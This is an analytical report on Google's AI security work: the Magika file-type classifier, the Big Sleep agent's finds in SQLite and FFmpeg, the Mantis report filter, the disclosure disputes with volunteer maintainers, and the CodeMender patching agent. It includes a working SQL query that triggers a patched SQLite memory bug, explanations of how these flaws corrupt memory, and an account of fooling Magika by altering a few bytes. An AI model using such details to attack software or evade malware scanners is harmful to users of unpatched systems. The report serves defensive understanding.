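# Google's AI Cyber Defense Initiative and its agents for finding and patching software vulnerabilities

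## Google's 2024 initiative, its argument for defenders and the Magika tool

The AI Cyber Defense Initiative is a programme of grants, training, software and policy proposals that Google launched on 16 February 2024, to coincide with the Munich Security Conference. It rests on the claim that artificial intelligence can end attackers' long-standing advantage over defenders in computer security. Attackers have this advantage, which security professionals call the defender's dilemma, because they need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. Google has since built two agents, which are language models that use tools such as a debugger to work towards a goal in steps. Big Sleep searches software for flaws, and CodeMender repairs them. Magika, the tool that accompanied the 2024 launch, is a small program that identifies a file's type.

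### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker make the software do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or input that uses the flaw. Developers remove a vulnerability with a patch, a change to the code that protects only the users who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is publicly available. Known vulnerabilities usually get a numbered entry, or CVE, in a public catalogue.

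Many severe vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs, errors that let a program read or write memory it should not access. Languages such as C and C++ largely rely on the programmer to track where each piece of data begins and ends. If a program sets aside room for ten characters and then writes twelve, the last two overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who controls the extra characters can sometimes take over the program. Reading past the end of a buffer does less damage but can leak secrets such as passwords.

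Fuzzing finds such bugs automatically by feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and recording which ones make it fail. Since 2016 Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after each project and decide which changes to accept.

A program can misuse memory without crashing, and a fuzzer alone would miss that. Developers add a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler builds into a test version of the program, so that it stops and prints a report as soon as it touches the wrong memory. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), the report that accompanied the initiative, reproduces an example from November 2023. Gemini, Google's family of language models, had written a new fuzz test for an open-source project, and the sanitizer caught the program reading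 one byte outside its buffer when the input was a single whitespace character.

### What Google announced in Munich

In *How AI can strengthen digital security*, Venables and Hansen (2024), two of Google's senior security executives, grouped the commitments under "secure", "empower" and "advance". The only sum they presented as new was $2 million for research grants and partnerships, with recipients at institutions including the University of Chicago, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The money was to support work on verifying code, understanding how AI can help with attacks and countermeasures, and making language models harder to subvert. Venables and Hansen named no projects and gave no breakdown of the sum, so outsiders have little to check the grants against.

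Google also announced a new group of 17 startups from the UK, the US and the EU, and promised them AI tools, training and help with expanding abroad. It had made Magika open source the day before.

The larger figures in the announcement are for spending that was already under way. The $5 billion for European data centres covers 2019 to 2024, so five of the six years had passed, and the centres serve Google's cloud business in general. Google had announced its $15 million programme of university cybersecurity seminars the year before in Málaga. In Munich it extended the programme to all of Europe, but Venables and Hansen gave no separate cost for the extension. Because the data-centre figure is 2,500 times the size of the grants, adding up the announced numbers gives a poor idea of what the initiative itself cost.

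Google repeated the commitments for diplomats and ministers in a companion post, *Working together to address AI risks and opportunities at MSC*. It presented AI as a way to strengthen the cyber defences of the world's democracies, but acknowledged that "bad actors" could use it too.

### The argument of the report

In *Secure, Empower, Advance*, Google attributes the defender's dilemma to how the internet grew. Engineers designed its founding protocols to deliver data even when parts of the network failed, and put little emphasis on checking who was sending it or whether they had permission. Developers then added many layers of software. Each layer hides the complexity beneath it without removing it, and vulnerabilities arise where the layers interact.

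Attackers have an advantage in resources, because most of the millions of organisations worth attacking employ no IT staff, let alone security specialists. Large companies do have specialists, but they must sort through a great many alerts and prepare for dozens of scenarios, while an attacker can concentrate on one target and wait for a mistake. Attackers also have an advantage in information, because somebody who finds a vulnerability in widely used software can keep it secret and use it for years. Google adds that over 40% of the zero-days it discovered in 2022 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. Evidently defenders had often fixed one instance of a mistake and left similar ones in place.

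Google proposes using AI to help defenders deal with complexity and a lack of expertise. A model can read far more code than a person can, explain in plain language what an unfamiliar file does, detect a badly configured network and warn a developer about an error before it reaches users. Many small organisations know little or nothing about security, and Google writes that AI "can put a capable security expert in each of them".

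The report expects defenders to gain more than attackers mainly because of a difference in skill. If AI helps beginners most, as early workplace studies suggested, it should favour defenders, many of whom have no security skills, over attackers, who already have some.

However, AI could also increase the number of attackers by giving more people the skill to break into a company. Google expects it to strengthen attackers "with limited resources and capabilities", much as ready-made attack kits have done. The argument also depends on small organisations using the new tools. Google's answer is to build AI into browsers, devices and cloud platforms, so that an accounting firm doesn't have to buy and run a separate product. This seems right for firms on modern platforms, but much less suitable for those with old equipment that nobody updates.

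Google expects AI that finds vulnerabilities to help defenders more than attackers, because developers can use it while building software and remove flaws before release. It concedes that attackers can use the same technology to find flaws to exploit, and that the result could be another arms race. Google's argument is persuasive for new code, but when software already runs on millions of machines, both sides can search the same code, and defenders must then write a patch and get people to install it. Google offered no measurements in 2024 to settle the question. By its own account, attackers who broke into systems at that time used AI little, and mainly to deceive people.

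In the report, Google also describes data as an advantage for defenders, though a "tenuous" and "fragile" one. A security company can train a model on what it sees across hundreds or thousands of customers, which few attackers can match. But some attackers will have better models than some defenders, and attackers can also steal or subvert defenders' models.

The most concrete evidence on repair is that Gemini fixed 15% of the bugs that Google's sanitizers had found during testing, producing hundreds of patches. Google described the rate as "seemingly modest" but valuable, given how many such bugs turn up every year, and expected it to rise. Sanitizer bugs are a good place to start because the sanitizer's output already shows what went wrong and where. Google's report does not give the total number of bugs or explain what counted as a successful fix. The result showed that a language model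 could take over some routine repair work at Google, but not whether maintainers elsewhere would accept the patches or how quickly users would install them.

### What Google asked of governments

Google also used the report to lobby governments, asking them not to let users opt out of AI systems that perform security functions. It argued that one person who switches off a protection can endanger others on the same network, as already happens when people disable automatic updates. It also asked to remain free to train models on publicly available data, arguing that a ban would restrict only those who obey the law. Finally, Google opposed rules that would keep AI out of critical infrastructure and other high-risk systems, where attackers are most active and defenders most need good tools.

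These requests would suit Google, which sells cloud services and security products and trains its models on public data. Much of the report's evidence comes from Google's own products, and Google dismisses the methods of "legacy vendors" as reactive and too manual. It asks that new AI rules not "inhibit market access for AI security innovations" and that governments update their procurement rules for cloud services.

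Google's arguments may still be right, and the one about automatic updates is good. But Google wants the exemption from opt-outs to extend beyond such updates to systems that score how likely an interaction is to be fraudulent. A wrong score can make someone lose a payment or an account, which gives them reason to want a way out of the automated decision. Google concedes only that safeguards "may be necessary" to make sure such a system really serves security.

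### How Magika works

Magika identifies a file's type, which a service like Gmail needs to know before it can choose a scanner for malicious software (malware). The best malware scanners specialise in one type of file, such as PDFs or Office documents, and are too slow and expensive to run on every file. A file's name is not a reliable guide to its type, since anyone can rename a program to look like a photograph.

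Misidentifying a file's type can make later security checks ineffective. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes a 2020 test in which four commercial security tools missed all 199 malicious files that were valid both as JPEG images and as Java programs. The tools most likely classified the files as images and never examined the program inside, though nobody could prove it.

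Older tools rely on handwritten rules. The standard one, the Unix command `file`, is about fifty years old. Such rules work well for formats that begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, such as PDF, but badly for source code and other text. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) show a JavaScript snippet that `file` recognises only if the spaces around an equals sign are deleted.

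Magika replaces the rules with a small neural network. It strips any blank space from both ends of a file, then uses only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end, so a very large file takes hardly longer than a small one. The network turns these 1,536 bytes into a probability for each file type it can identify. The version that Fratantonio and colleagues describe can identify 113 types. They trained it on 24 million files from the code-hosting site GitHub and from VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. The model takes up about one megabyte and runs on an ordinary processor.

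Magika returns the most probable file type only if its probability clears a threshold set for that type. The developers set separate thresholds because a score of 0.80, for example, was reliable for HTML but unreliable for PDF. For each type, they required a precision of 99%, meaning that 99 of every 100 files given a label really are of that type, and then chose the threshold with the highest recall, the share of all files of that type that Magika finds. If no type clears its threshold, Magika returns a generic label for text or unknown data. This is sensible for a malware scanner, because a generic label does less harm than a wrong specific one.

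### How accurate it is

Fratantonio and colleagues compared Magika with four older tools on 1.2 million files they had kept out of Magika's training data. For each file type, they combined precision (P) and recall (R) into an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high, and then averaged the scores.

| File types | Magika | Best older tool, on the types it supports | Best older tool, on all types tested |
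|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (images, programs, archives) | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| Text (source code, configuration files) | 99% | 77% | 52% |
| Overall | 99% | 88% | 72% |

Nearly all of Magika's improvement over older tools is in identifying text formats. The older tools already identified PDFs and PNG images perfectly. For Visual Basic macros, a common way to spread malware through Office documents, Magika's F1 score was 49 points higher than the best alternative's.

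In the Munich announcement, Venables and Hansen claimed a 30% boost in accuracy overall and up to 95% higher precision on difficult formats such as Visual Basic, JavaScript and PowerShell. A day earlier, Google's launch post, *Magika* (2024), had reported an advantage of about 20% over other tools and a 50% improvement over Google's own earlier rules. In the research paper, the overall gain is 12 points on the types that the best older tool supports and 27 points on all types. The 30% claim is close only to the 27-point figure, which counts unsupported types against the older tools.

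The 95% figure is harder to trace. In the paper, Magika's gains over the best older tool for each format are 49 points for Visual Basic, 12 for JavaScript and 8 for PowerShell. A gap of about 95 points does appear against a weaker tool, since `file` scored 1% on PowerShell. The numbers need not match exactly, because the announcement uses precision and the paper uses F1. But Venables and Hansen did not name the tool they were comparing with, so the paper's figures are the better ones to use.

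To avoid mislabelled examples, Fratantonio and colleagues excluded every VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine had flagged as malicious. The 99% figure therefore describes ordinary files, and malware authors have good reason to make unusual ones. Gmail provides better evidence of Magika's practical value. The developers estimate that it sends several million files a day there to specialised Office scanners that would otherwise not have examined them, though only Google can check this estimate.

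Outside tests have produced lower scores. Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026), in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, measured an average F1 of 0.91 for Magika on text and code files, against 0.98 for their own model. They work for CrowdStrike, a competing security company, and drew their test files from the same collection as their model's training data, which favours their model. Bommarito (2026), in *MimeLens*, found that Magika matched the reference label for 72% of files and his own model for 83%. The reference labels came from the rule library behind `file`, so the test rewards agreement with the older tool, as Bommarito points out. Neither result refutes Google's 99%, but both suggest that users should test Magika on their own files before relying on that figure.

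The first stable version of Magika, announced in November 2025, recognises more than 200 file types, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025). For rare formats, the developers used Gemini to make artificial training samples by translating existing files from one format into another. Google's *Magika Python Package* lists 1.0.3, from May 2026, as the latest release. The command-line program is numbered separately and has reached 1.1.0, according to Google's *magika-cli*. Although Magika was the only piece of software in the Munich announcement, the project page, Google's *Magika*, carries a disclaimer that it "is not an official Google project" and comes without support.

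### Fooling Magika

Magika's developers warned in their paper that attackers might alter a file slightly so that Magika would misidentify its type while the file still worked. A team from Google and Google DeepMind, including some of those developers, then tested this. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF past its scanners to their own account, although this took further steps besides deceiving Magika.

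The attack was so effective partly because Google had published the same model that Gmail was using, which let the researchers practise on an exact copy. Retraining the private model or changing its design did not help enough against an attacker willing to train many substitute models. Gmail adopted a defence that scrambles the input with a secret key before passing it to the model. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against this version 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

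Open release thus helped both the attack and the repair, and Nasr and colleagues say that one benefit of publishing the model is that outsiders can study a real system. However, the repair protects Gmail only while the key stays secret, and an organisation that runs the public model unchanged does not have that protection.

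## Big Sleep and the flaws it found in SQLite

Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent, tries to confirm each suspected vulnerability by making the program crash. Google DeepMind developed it with Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Its best-known finds are two flaws in SQLite, a small open-source database engine that developers build into other programs.

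### Project Naptime

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, an experiment that Project Zero began in mid-2023 and that Glazunov and Brand (2024) described the following June. The name refers to the naps the researchers hoped to take while the system did their work. They wanted a language model to work as a human researcher does, by guessing where a flaw might be, testing the guess and revising it.

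Naptime gives the model four tools. A code browser shows the source of any function and lists the places that use it. A Python interpreter lets the model calculate exactly and build complicated inputs. A debugger runs the target program on those inputs and can pause it to show the values of its variables. With the fourth tool, the reporter, the model either gives up or submits an input meant to expose a flaw. A separate controller then checks the submission, usually by confirming that the program crashes, so it rejects even a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist. The researchers compile the program with a sanitizer, which makes it crash on memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

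Glazunov and Brand tried Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta. Meta's researchers had shown each model a whole program and asked for an input that would crash it, without giving the model room to reason first. They concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. With Naptime, the top score on the buffer-overflow tests rose from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00. On a harder set of memory-safety tests, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

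These headline gains compare up to 20 attempts with Naptime against Meta's original results. With 20 attempts in each condition, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 on buffer overflows without the tools and 1.00 with them, so most of that gain came from the tools. The results on the harder tests are less clear. Some of these tests had an unintended easy solution, and after Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 without the tools and 0.55 with them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the tools on a single attempt, but much better over 20.

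The models are long out of date, but Big Sleep kept the design. At the time, Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to a security researcher's daily work. Every test program contained a flaw that command-line input could reach, whereas a researcher studying a real program first has to work out where to look and what an attacker could control.

### The first flaw

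Big Sleep's first success came from variant analysis, which means starting from a known or fixed bug and looking for similar ones nearby. Attackers already do this by hand, which is why many of the zero-days Google counted in 2022 resembled older flaws. Google Project Zero argued that the task suits language models better than open-ended search, because the earlier bug gives them a concrete theory to test.

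In autumn 2024 the team tried the method on SQLite, partly because an entrant in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, had found a less serious flaw there. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. They then gave the agent a change and the developers' description of it, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain in the current version.

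The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and began with a change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables. A virtual table looks like an ordinary table to the user, but code supplies its contents. The agent flagged a possible error in how SQLite handled the conditions in such queries, and it adapted a test that the developers had included with the change. The test failed because it needed an extension missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent then searched the source code for available virtual tables, picked `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers, and rewrote the test to use it. This led to a crash in a function only loosely related to the original change.

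After the crash, the agent worked out the cause and wrote a one-line query that triggers it:

`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The query selects, from the numbers 1 to 10, only the row whose internal row number is 1. SQLite refers to columns by number, starting from 0, and uses −1 for the row number, which isn't an ordinary column. The faulty function subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in an array with seven slots. The result is 0, 1 or 2 for the columns the programmer had in mind, but −2 for the row number.

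C doesn't catch the mistake, so SQLite writes to memory just before the array begins. In Google's tests, that memory held half of a pointer, a variable containing the address of the data SQLite reads next. On its next pass through the loop, SQLite follows the damaged pointer to the wrong address. The team judged the result "likely exploitable".

The agent's copy of SQLite included debugging checks that released versions leave out, and one of these stopped the program as soon as the position fell outside the range 0 to 2. The agent's run therefore did not demonstrate that attackers could exploit the flaw. That claim rests on the researchers' analysis, which other programmers can check against the published code.

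SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in early October 2024, on the day Google reported it and before it appeared in an official release. The Big Sleep team believed the discovery was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software.

### Why fuzzing had missed it

OSS-Fuzz also tests SQLite but, surprisingly, had not found such a short query. This is mainly because its copy of SQLite doesn't include `generate_series`. Another fuzzing program included a version of the function from before the mistake. A third setup could have tested the faulty version, but few people seem to use it.

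To find out whether a properly configured fuzzer would have caught the flaw, Google Project Zero ran one called AFL on the same program the agent had tested. The researchers first made sure that AFL's starting examples contained both `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours. They tried to make the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary, but AFL seemed able to find the flaw quickly only if it started from a query very close to the one that causes the crash. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them further, which doesn't help much when a harmless query and a dangerous one run nearly the same lines and differ only in a number.

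The experiment was small. 150 CPU-hours is about six days on a single processor core, while OSS-Fuzz runs continuously. The team admitted that AFL is a poor match for database queries, because most random changes to a query produce text that SQLite rejects immediately. They didn't report how many code changes the agent had examined without success, or how much computing it had used, so its efficiency can't be compared with the fuzzer's. They thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be "at least as effective". The find is good evidence that an agent could discover a real flaw in heavily tested code, but weak evidence that agents were better than fuzzers in 2024.

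### CVE-2025-6965

The following July, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that Big Sleep had discovered a critical SQLite vulnerability that was "known only to threat actors". Walker wrote in *A summer of security* (2025) that Google had predicted that attackers were about to use the flaw and had "cut it off beforehand". He believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

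The search began with Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers. Google told The Hacker News that the group had found signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown vulnerability, but that it could not identify the flaw. The group passed its "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence work, wrote in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news* (2025) that a person in the agent's place would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, while knowing that an attack was coming.

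So human analysts supplied the warning and the clues, and Big Sleep helped to find the faulty code. The prediction that Walker described was mostly the analysts' work. The entry Google filed in MITRE's catalogue, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits the discovery to Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

Google published a technical advisory on the flaw in August 2025, which Coopersmith (2025) forwarded to a security mailing list in a message titled *SQLite*. When a query calculates something like a sum or a count, SQLite numbers the columns involved. It stored these numbers in a 16-bit variable with a maximum of 32,767, so the next number wrapped round to −32,768. As in the first case, SQLite then used a negative number as a position in an array. It read from memory outside the array and wrote back to the same place.

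Outsiders can't check Google's claim that it foiled an attack. Google did not name the attackers or reveal what they had prepared, and it refused to give SecurityWeek more technical details, according to the outlet's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. It remained unclear what information the analysts had given Big Sleep and how Google knew that an attack was likely. Security companies often have good reason to keep such details secret, since attackers could use them to avoid detection.

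The public evidence is consistent with that claim but does not confirm it. SecurityWeek found no reports of anyone exploiting a SQLite flaw in a real attack. The list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, contained no SQLite flaws at the time, though the list is known to be incomplete. In April 2026, CISA noted in the catalogue entry that demonstration code for CVE-2025-6965 existed, but did not mark the flaw as exploited. This evidence fits Google having stopped the attack in time, but it also fits the attackers never having been close to launching it.

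SQLite's developers say they fixed the flaw on 27 June 2025 and released the new version the next day, but Google's advisory dates the report to 28 June and the fix to 30 June. Either way, the fix was available at least two weeks before Walker's announcement. It could not protect everyone immediately, because companies that build SQLite into their products have to update those products too. In October 2026 the catalogue entry still listed versions of several Siemens industrial products as affected.

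### How severe it was

Walker called the flaw "critical", a term that in CVSS, the standard system for scoring vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, applies only to scores of 9.0 or more. Google gave the flaw 7.2, which counts as high, in the catalogue entry published on the day of Walker's announcement. It also marked the urgency as "green", the second-lowest of four levels.

The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) lists both the 7.2 and a higher score of 9.8, which uses an older version of CVSS. The change log in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) dates the 9.8 rating to 22 July, a week after Walker's post, so he can't have been relying on it. The 9.8 is higher mainly because it is based on an easy attack by somebody with no prior access, whereas Google's 7.2 is based on a difficult attack by somebody who already has limited access.

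Google's assumptions seem more realistic. In *CVE-2025-6965*, the Linux company Red Hat scored the flaw at 7.7, using the older version of CVSS, and called it "Important rather than Critical". An attacker would need to send carefully built queries to the database, and most applications tightly control what reaches it. Red Hat also knew of no evidence that the flaw lets an attacker run their own code, although Google's advisory warns that it can.

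SQLite's developers are even more sceptical. They argue that every vulnerability reported in SQLite requires an attacker who can either run any query or get an application to open a malicious database file, and that few applications allow either. In their view, many entries in the catalogue exaggerate the danger because researchers earn prestige or money from severe findings.

So "critical" was too strong for most programs that contain SQLite. It may have been right for the attackers' intended target if that target let them run their own queries, but only Google and the attackers know whether it did.

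### Finds since 2025

In August 2025 Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found, in programs such as the video software FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. A Google spokesperson said that the agent found and reproduced each one without human help, and that an expert checked every report before Google sent it, according to Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*. Google lists the vulnerabilities on a public page after disclosing them, so they are easier to check than most of its claims about AI and security.

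That figure of 20 is the clearest count for Big Sleep alone, because Google's later numbers combine its findings with those of other tools. The Chrome browser is the main example. In 2025 Big Sleep found bugs in Chrome's graphics code and in the engine that runs JavaScript. By mid-2026 Google was running Big Sleep and the patching agent CodeMender on changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that in May 2026 this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users.

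In early 2026 the Chrome team also built a newer system around Gemini to search the rest of the browser's code. It found a flaw that was more than 13 years old. An attacker who had already taken over the part of Chrome that displays web pages could use the flaw to trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer.

Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek put the total for 2026 at over 1,800 by late July and attributed the surge to the Gemini system. Outside researchers probably contributed too, since by March they had sent Google more bug reports than in all of 2025. The total doesn't separate their discoveries from those of Google's agents.

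The Chrome team still uses its fuzzers. Google finds them especially good at catching bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact or when a user combines seemingly unrelated operations.

Google now scans code this way well beyond Chrome, using agents to check every change to the hundreds of millions of lines of code that run its infrastructure. Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan (2026) report in *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* that this prevents hundreds of vulnerabilities a month. If the figure is right, it strongly supports Google's 2024 argument about removing flaws before release. But these flaws never become public, so nobody outside Google can judge how many were serious or how many an older tool would have caught.

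### Filtering out false reports

The main weakness of AI code scanning is false alarms. *How Google Cloud Security uses AI internally* (Betz and Shah, 2026) says that when developers simply ask a model to find bugs in their code, fewer than 7% of the reports are correct. A reviewer would therefore have to read more than 14 reports, on average, to find one real flaw.

Google Cloud built a system of agents called Mantis to deal with this problem. Mantis first writes a short summary of each file, then combines these into summaries of each directory and of the whole project. This cuts the text that the models have to process by more than 85%. A "strategist" agent uses the summaries to decide which parts of the code look risky and draws up a list of tasks. For each task, other agents read the original code, follow data from where it enters the program to where the program uses it, and check whether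 anything makes it safe along the way. Another group of agents removes duplicate findings and looks for reasons to reject the rest.

Finally, Mantis tests the surviving reports by attacking the program. An agent writes a trial exploit, and Mantis runs it on an isolated copy of the software. If the exploit works, the developers get a report with a demonstration attached, which Google's patching pipeline can also use as a starting point. If it fails, the supposed flaw is not reported to the developers. Naptime's controller worked on the same principle in 2024.

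This kind of test removes false reports well, but the agent may fail to write a working exploit for a real flaw, in which case the developers miss it. An exploit may also succeed in the test environment by a route that no real attacker could use. SQLite's developers make much the same complaint about human researchers. Betz and Shah don't say what share of Mantis's reports are correct, so it is hard to tell how much Mantis improves on the 7% they criticise. Google has released Mantis's core as open source, so others can measure this themselves, though the version Google uses internally is more complete.

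Crashes are also less useful for some kinds of flaw. If a website doesn't check whether a user may see a page, it will show the page without any error. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, looks for many flaws of this type with its Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness, and relies more heavily on people. A consultant first reviews the agents' description of how the software could be attacked. The agents then find where outside input enters the program and gather the relevant permission checks. They propose possible flaws, and several other agents assess each one. Consultants try to reproduce every flaw that the agents confirm and discard those that don't work in practice.

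Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that the harness found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days during one investigation into stolen company code. Over ten months it produced tens of thousands of findings but only 12 CVEs, with about a dozen more on the way. Flaws in a company's private code don't normally get a CVE, and one flaw can produce several findings, so the small number of CVEs doesn't mean that nearly all the findings were wrong. But outsiders can examine only the few findings that become public.

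## CodeMender and the work of fixing what AI finds

In 2025, Big Sleep's reports led to a public quarrel between Google and the developers of the video software FFmpeg over who should fix the flaws that AI finds. That October, Google announced CodeMender, an agent that writes patches.

### The FFmpeg dispute

Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and many media players rely on FFmpeg, and volunteers write almost all of it. In August 2025, FFmpeg maintainer Niedermayer (2025) told the project's mailing list in *fuzzer and security issues* that a "continuous stream of security issues" was helping to delay version 8.0. He counted 17 open security vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, several of which already had fixes, and said fully AI-generated reports from Big Sleep were now arriving too. Big Sleep's reports therefore added to an existing backlog.

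The quarrel became public at the end of October. Big Sleep had found a flaw in FFmpeg's code for a LucasArts video format. FFmpeg's developers said the flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 game, Rebel Assault II, and called the report "CVE slop" (Rudra, 2025). They also asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to "run AI to find security issues in people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix them. PiunikaWeb (2025) summed up their demand to Google as "just submit a patch".

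The flaw was more serious than the game's age suggests. FFmpeg can recognise a format from a file's contents, so an attacker could disguise a file in the old format by naming it like an ordinary video. Even checking whether a file uses the format can trigger the flaw, according to *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), an entry in the security catalogue of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution.

The flaw is a use-after-free, meaning the program keeps using memory it has already freed. When a frame has an invalid size, the decoder stops processing it but stores it anyway. If the file later calls for the stored frame, the decoder may move it to new memory and free the old memory. It then keeps reading from the old address and finally writes four bytes there. This could corrupt the program's record of which memory is in use, though Ubuntu's entry doesn't describe a working attack.

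Google reported the flaw on 21 August, and FFmpeg's developers apparently fixed it within about a day, according to a commenter in the online discussion *FFmpeg Dealing with a Security Researcher*. Their public complaint, which came about ten weeks later, was about the steady accumulation of such work. By then, this flaw can't have been keeping them busy.

Ubuntu decided not to add even the quick fix to six of its releases, from 16.04 to 25.10, because the changes were "too intrusive". Users of those releases need a newer version of FFmpeg to be protected.

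### Google's disclosure policy

Developers have 90 days to fix a flaw reported by Project Zero or Big Sleep. If they release a fix in time, Google publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise, it publishes them when the 90 days are up (Google Project Zero, 2019).

In July 2025 Google began a trial in which it also gives public notice about a week after reporting a flaw. The notice lists the project, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, promised that it would contain no technical details or demonstration code. Some press coverage was unclear about this limit. For example, Jacobs wrote in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* that researchers had to disclose vulnerabilities publicly within a week.

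The notice is meant for companies that build other people's code into their products. They are often slow to adopt available fixes, and Willis hoped an early warning would make them watch for a fix. He accepted that the notice would draw attention to unfixed bugs and could create "unwelcome noise" for some developers. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero last updated its public list.

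For FFmpeg, the notice seems fairly harmless, since attackers learn from it only that a very large program contains another flaw. The deadline matters more. It pressures companies that would otherwise leave their customers exposed. A company can respond by assigning more staff, but a volunteer project usually can't, so its volunteers have to take the time from other work or their evenings.

This pressure has contributed to maintainers quitting. Nick Wellnhofer stopped maintaining libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, and cited the number of minor security reports and the lack of pay, according to Jacobs. He had earlier complained of Project Zero's well-paid researchers "breathing down the necks of volunteers".

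Defenders of the policy reply that a flaw exists whether or not Google reports it. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard argued that publishing such information serves the public, even if it adds to maintainers' work. In a discussion copied on the site frontpage, a commenter pointed out that if a language model can find a flaw, criminals and spies may find it too. People who know about the flaw can protect themselves, for example by switching off a video format they never use.

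That last benefit comes late, because the early notice doesn't identify the format. It also does little for the many people who use FFmpeg inside another product and can't change its settings. Even so, the case for reporting real flaws is strong, and keeping them secret would leave FFmpeg's users worse off. But that doesn't mean volunteers should write every fix. Google depends on FFmpeg and has engineers who could do some of this work, so the developers' request for patches was reasonable.

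Google was sending bugs to FFmpeg years before language models could find any. By January 2014, the project had adopted more than a thousand fixes for bugs that Google had found (Google, 2014). AI has since reduced the resources needed to find more bugs.

In April 2026, FFmpeg's developers publicly thanked Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, for sending "real patches". Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without exposing it. When someone asked the developers why they weren't angry about sloppy AI contributions, they answered that the patches "appear to be written by humans", according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The article credits the fixes to the model, so it isn't clear how much of the code people wrote. Either way, FFmpeg's developers would accept an AI company's help if it came with usable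 fixes.

Other projects found that better reports could also take longer to assess. The developers of QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, saw bug reports rise sharply from about March 2026. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, writes that worthless reports have become harder to recognise. A single account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within minutes. One report ran to nearly 4,000 words and included a test program, yet Bennée couldn't tell whether the problem was critical and thought a specialist would need to judge it.

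By early October 2026, Google had paused its own program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its open-source software, after a "significant rise" in AI submissions, according to *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

### How CodeMender writes a patch

CodeMender starts by looking for a flaw's root cause, the mistake that must be fixed to remove the flaw. That mistake may be far from where the program crashes. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes CodeMender as an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that spends longer reasoning. The agent can search the source code and use a debugger to follow the program as it runs.

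It also has several tools for analysing programs. Static analysis examines the code without running it, while dynamic analysis observes it as it runs, and the agent can also fuzz the program. An SMT solver works out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions, for example whether a position in an array could ever exceed the array's length. A solver can sometimes rule out every bad input to a small piece of code, whereas ordinary tests check only the inputs somebody thought to try.

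In one of Google's examples, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, an overflow in memory that the program requested while running. CodeMender traced the problem to how the program read XML, a format that places labelled elements inside one another. The program incorrectly managed its stack, a list of the elements it had opened but not yet closed. An extra length check at the point of the crash might have stopped that crash but left the faulty stack to cause others. CodeMender's final patch changed only a few lines.

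After drafting a patch, CodeMender tests whether it removes the flaw and whether the rest of the program still works. It can use differential testing, which runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results. A second language model then checks the differences between the original and modified code for unintended changes in behaviour. If it finds a problem, the agent revises the patch and tries again.

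This comparison is difficult because a security patch has to change how the program handles a malicious input without changing its other behavior. The reviewing model must distinguish intended changes from accidental ones. It may also misread the code in the same way as the first model, so its approval is weaker evidence than passing a test that the patch could clearly fail.

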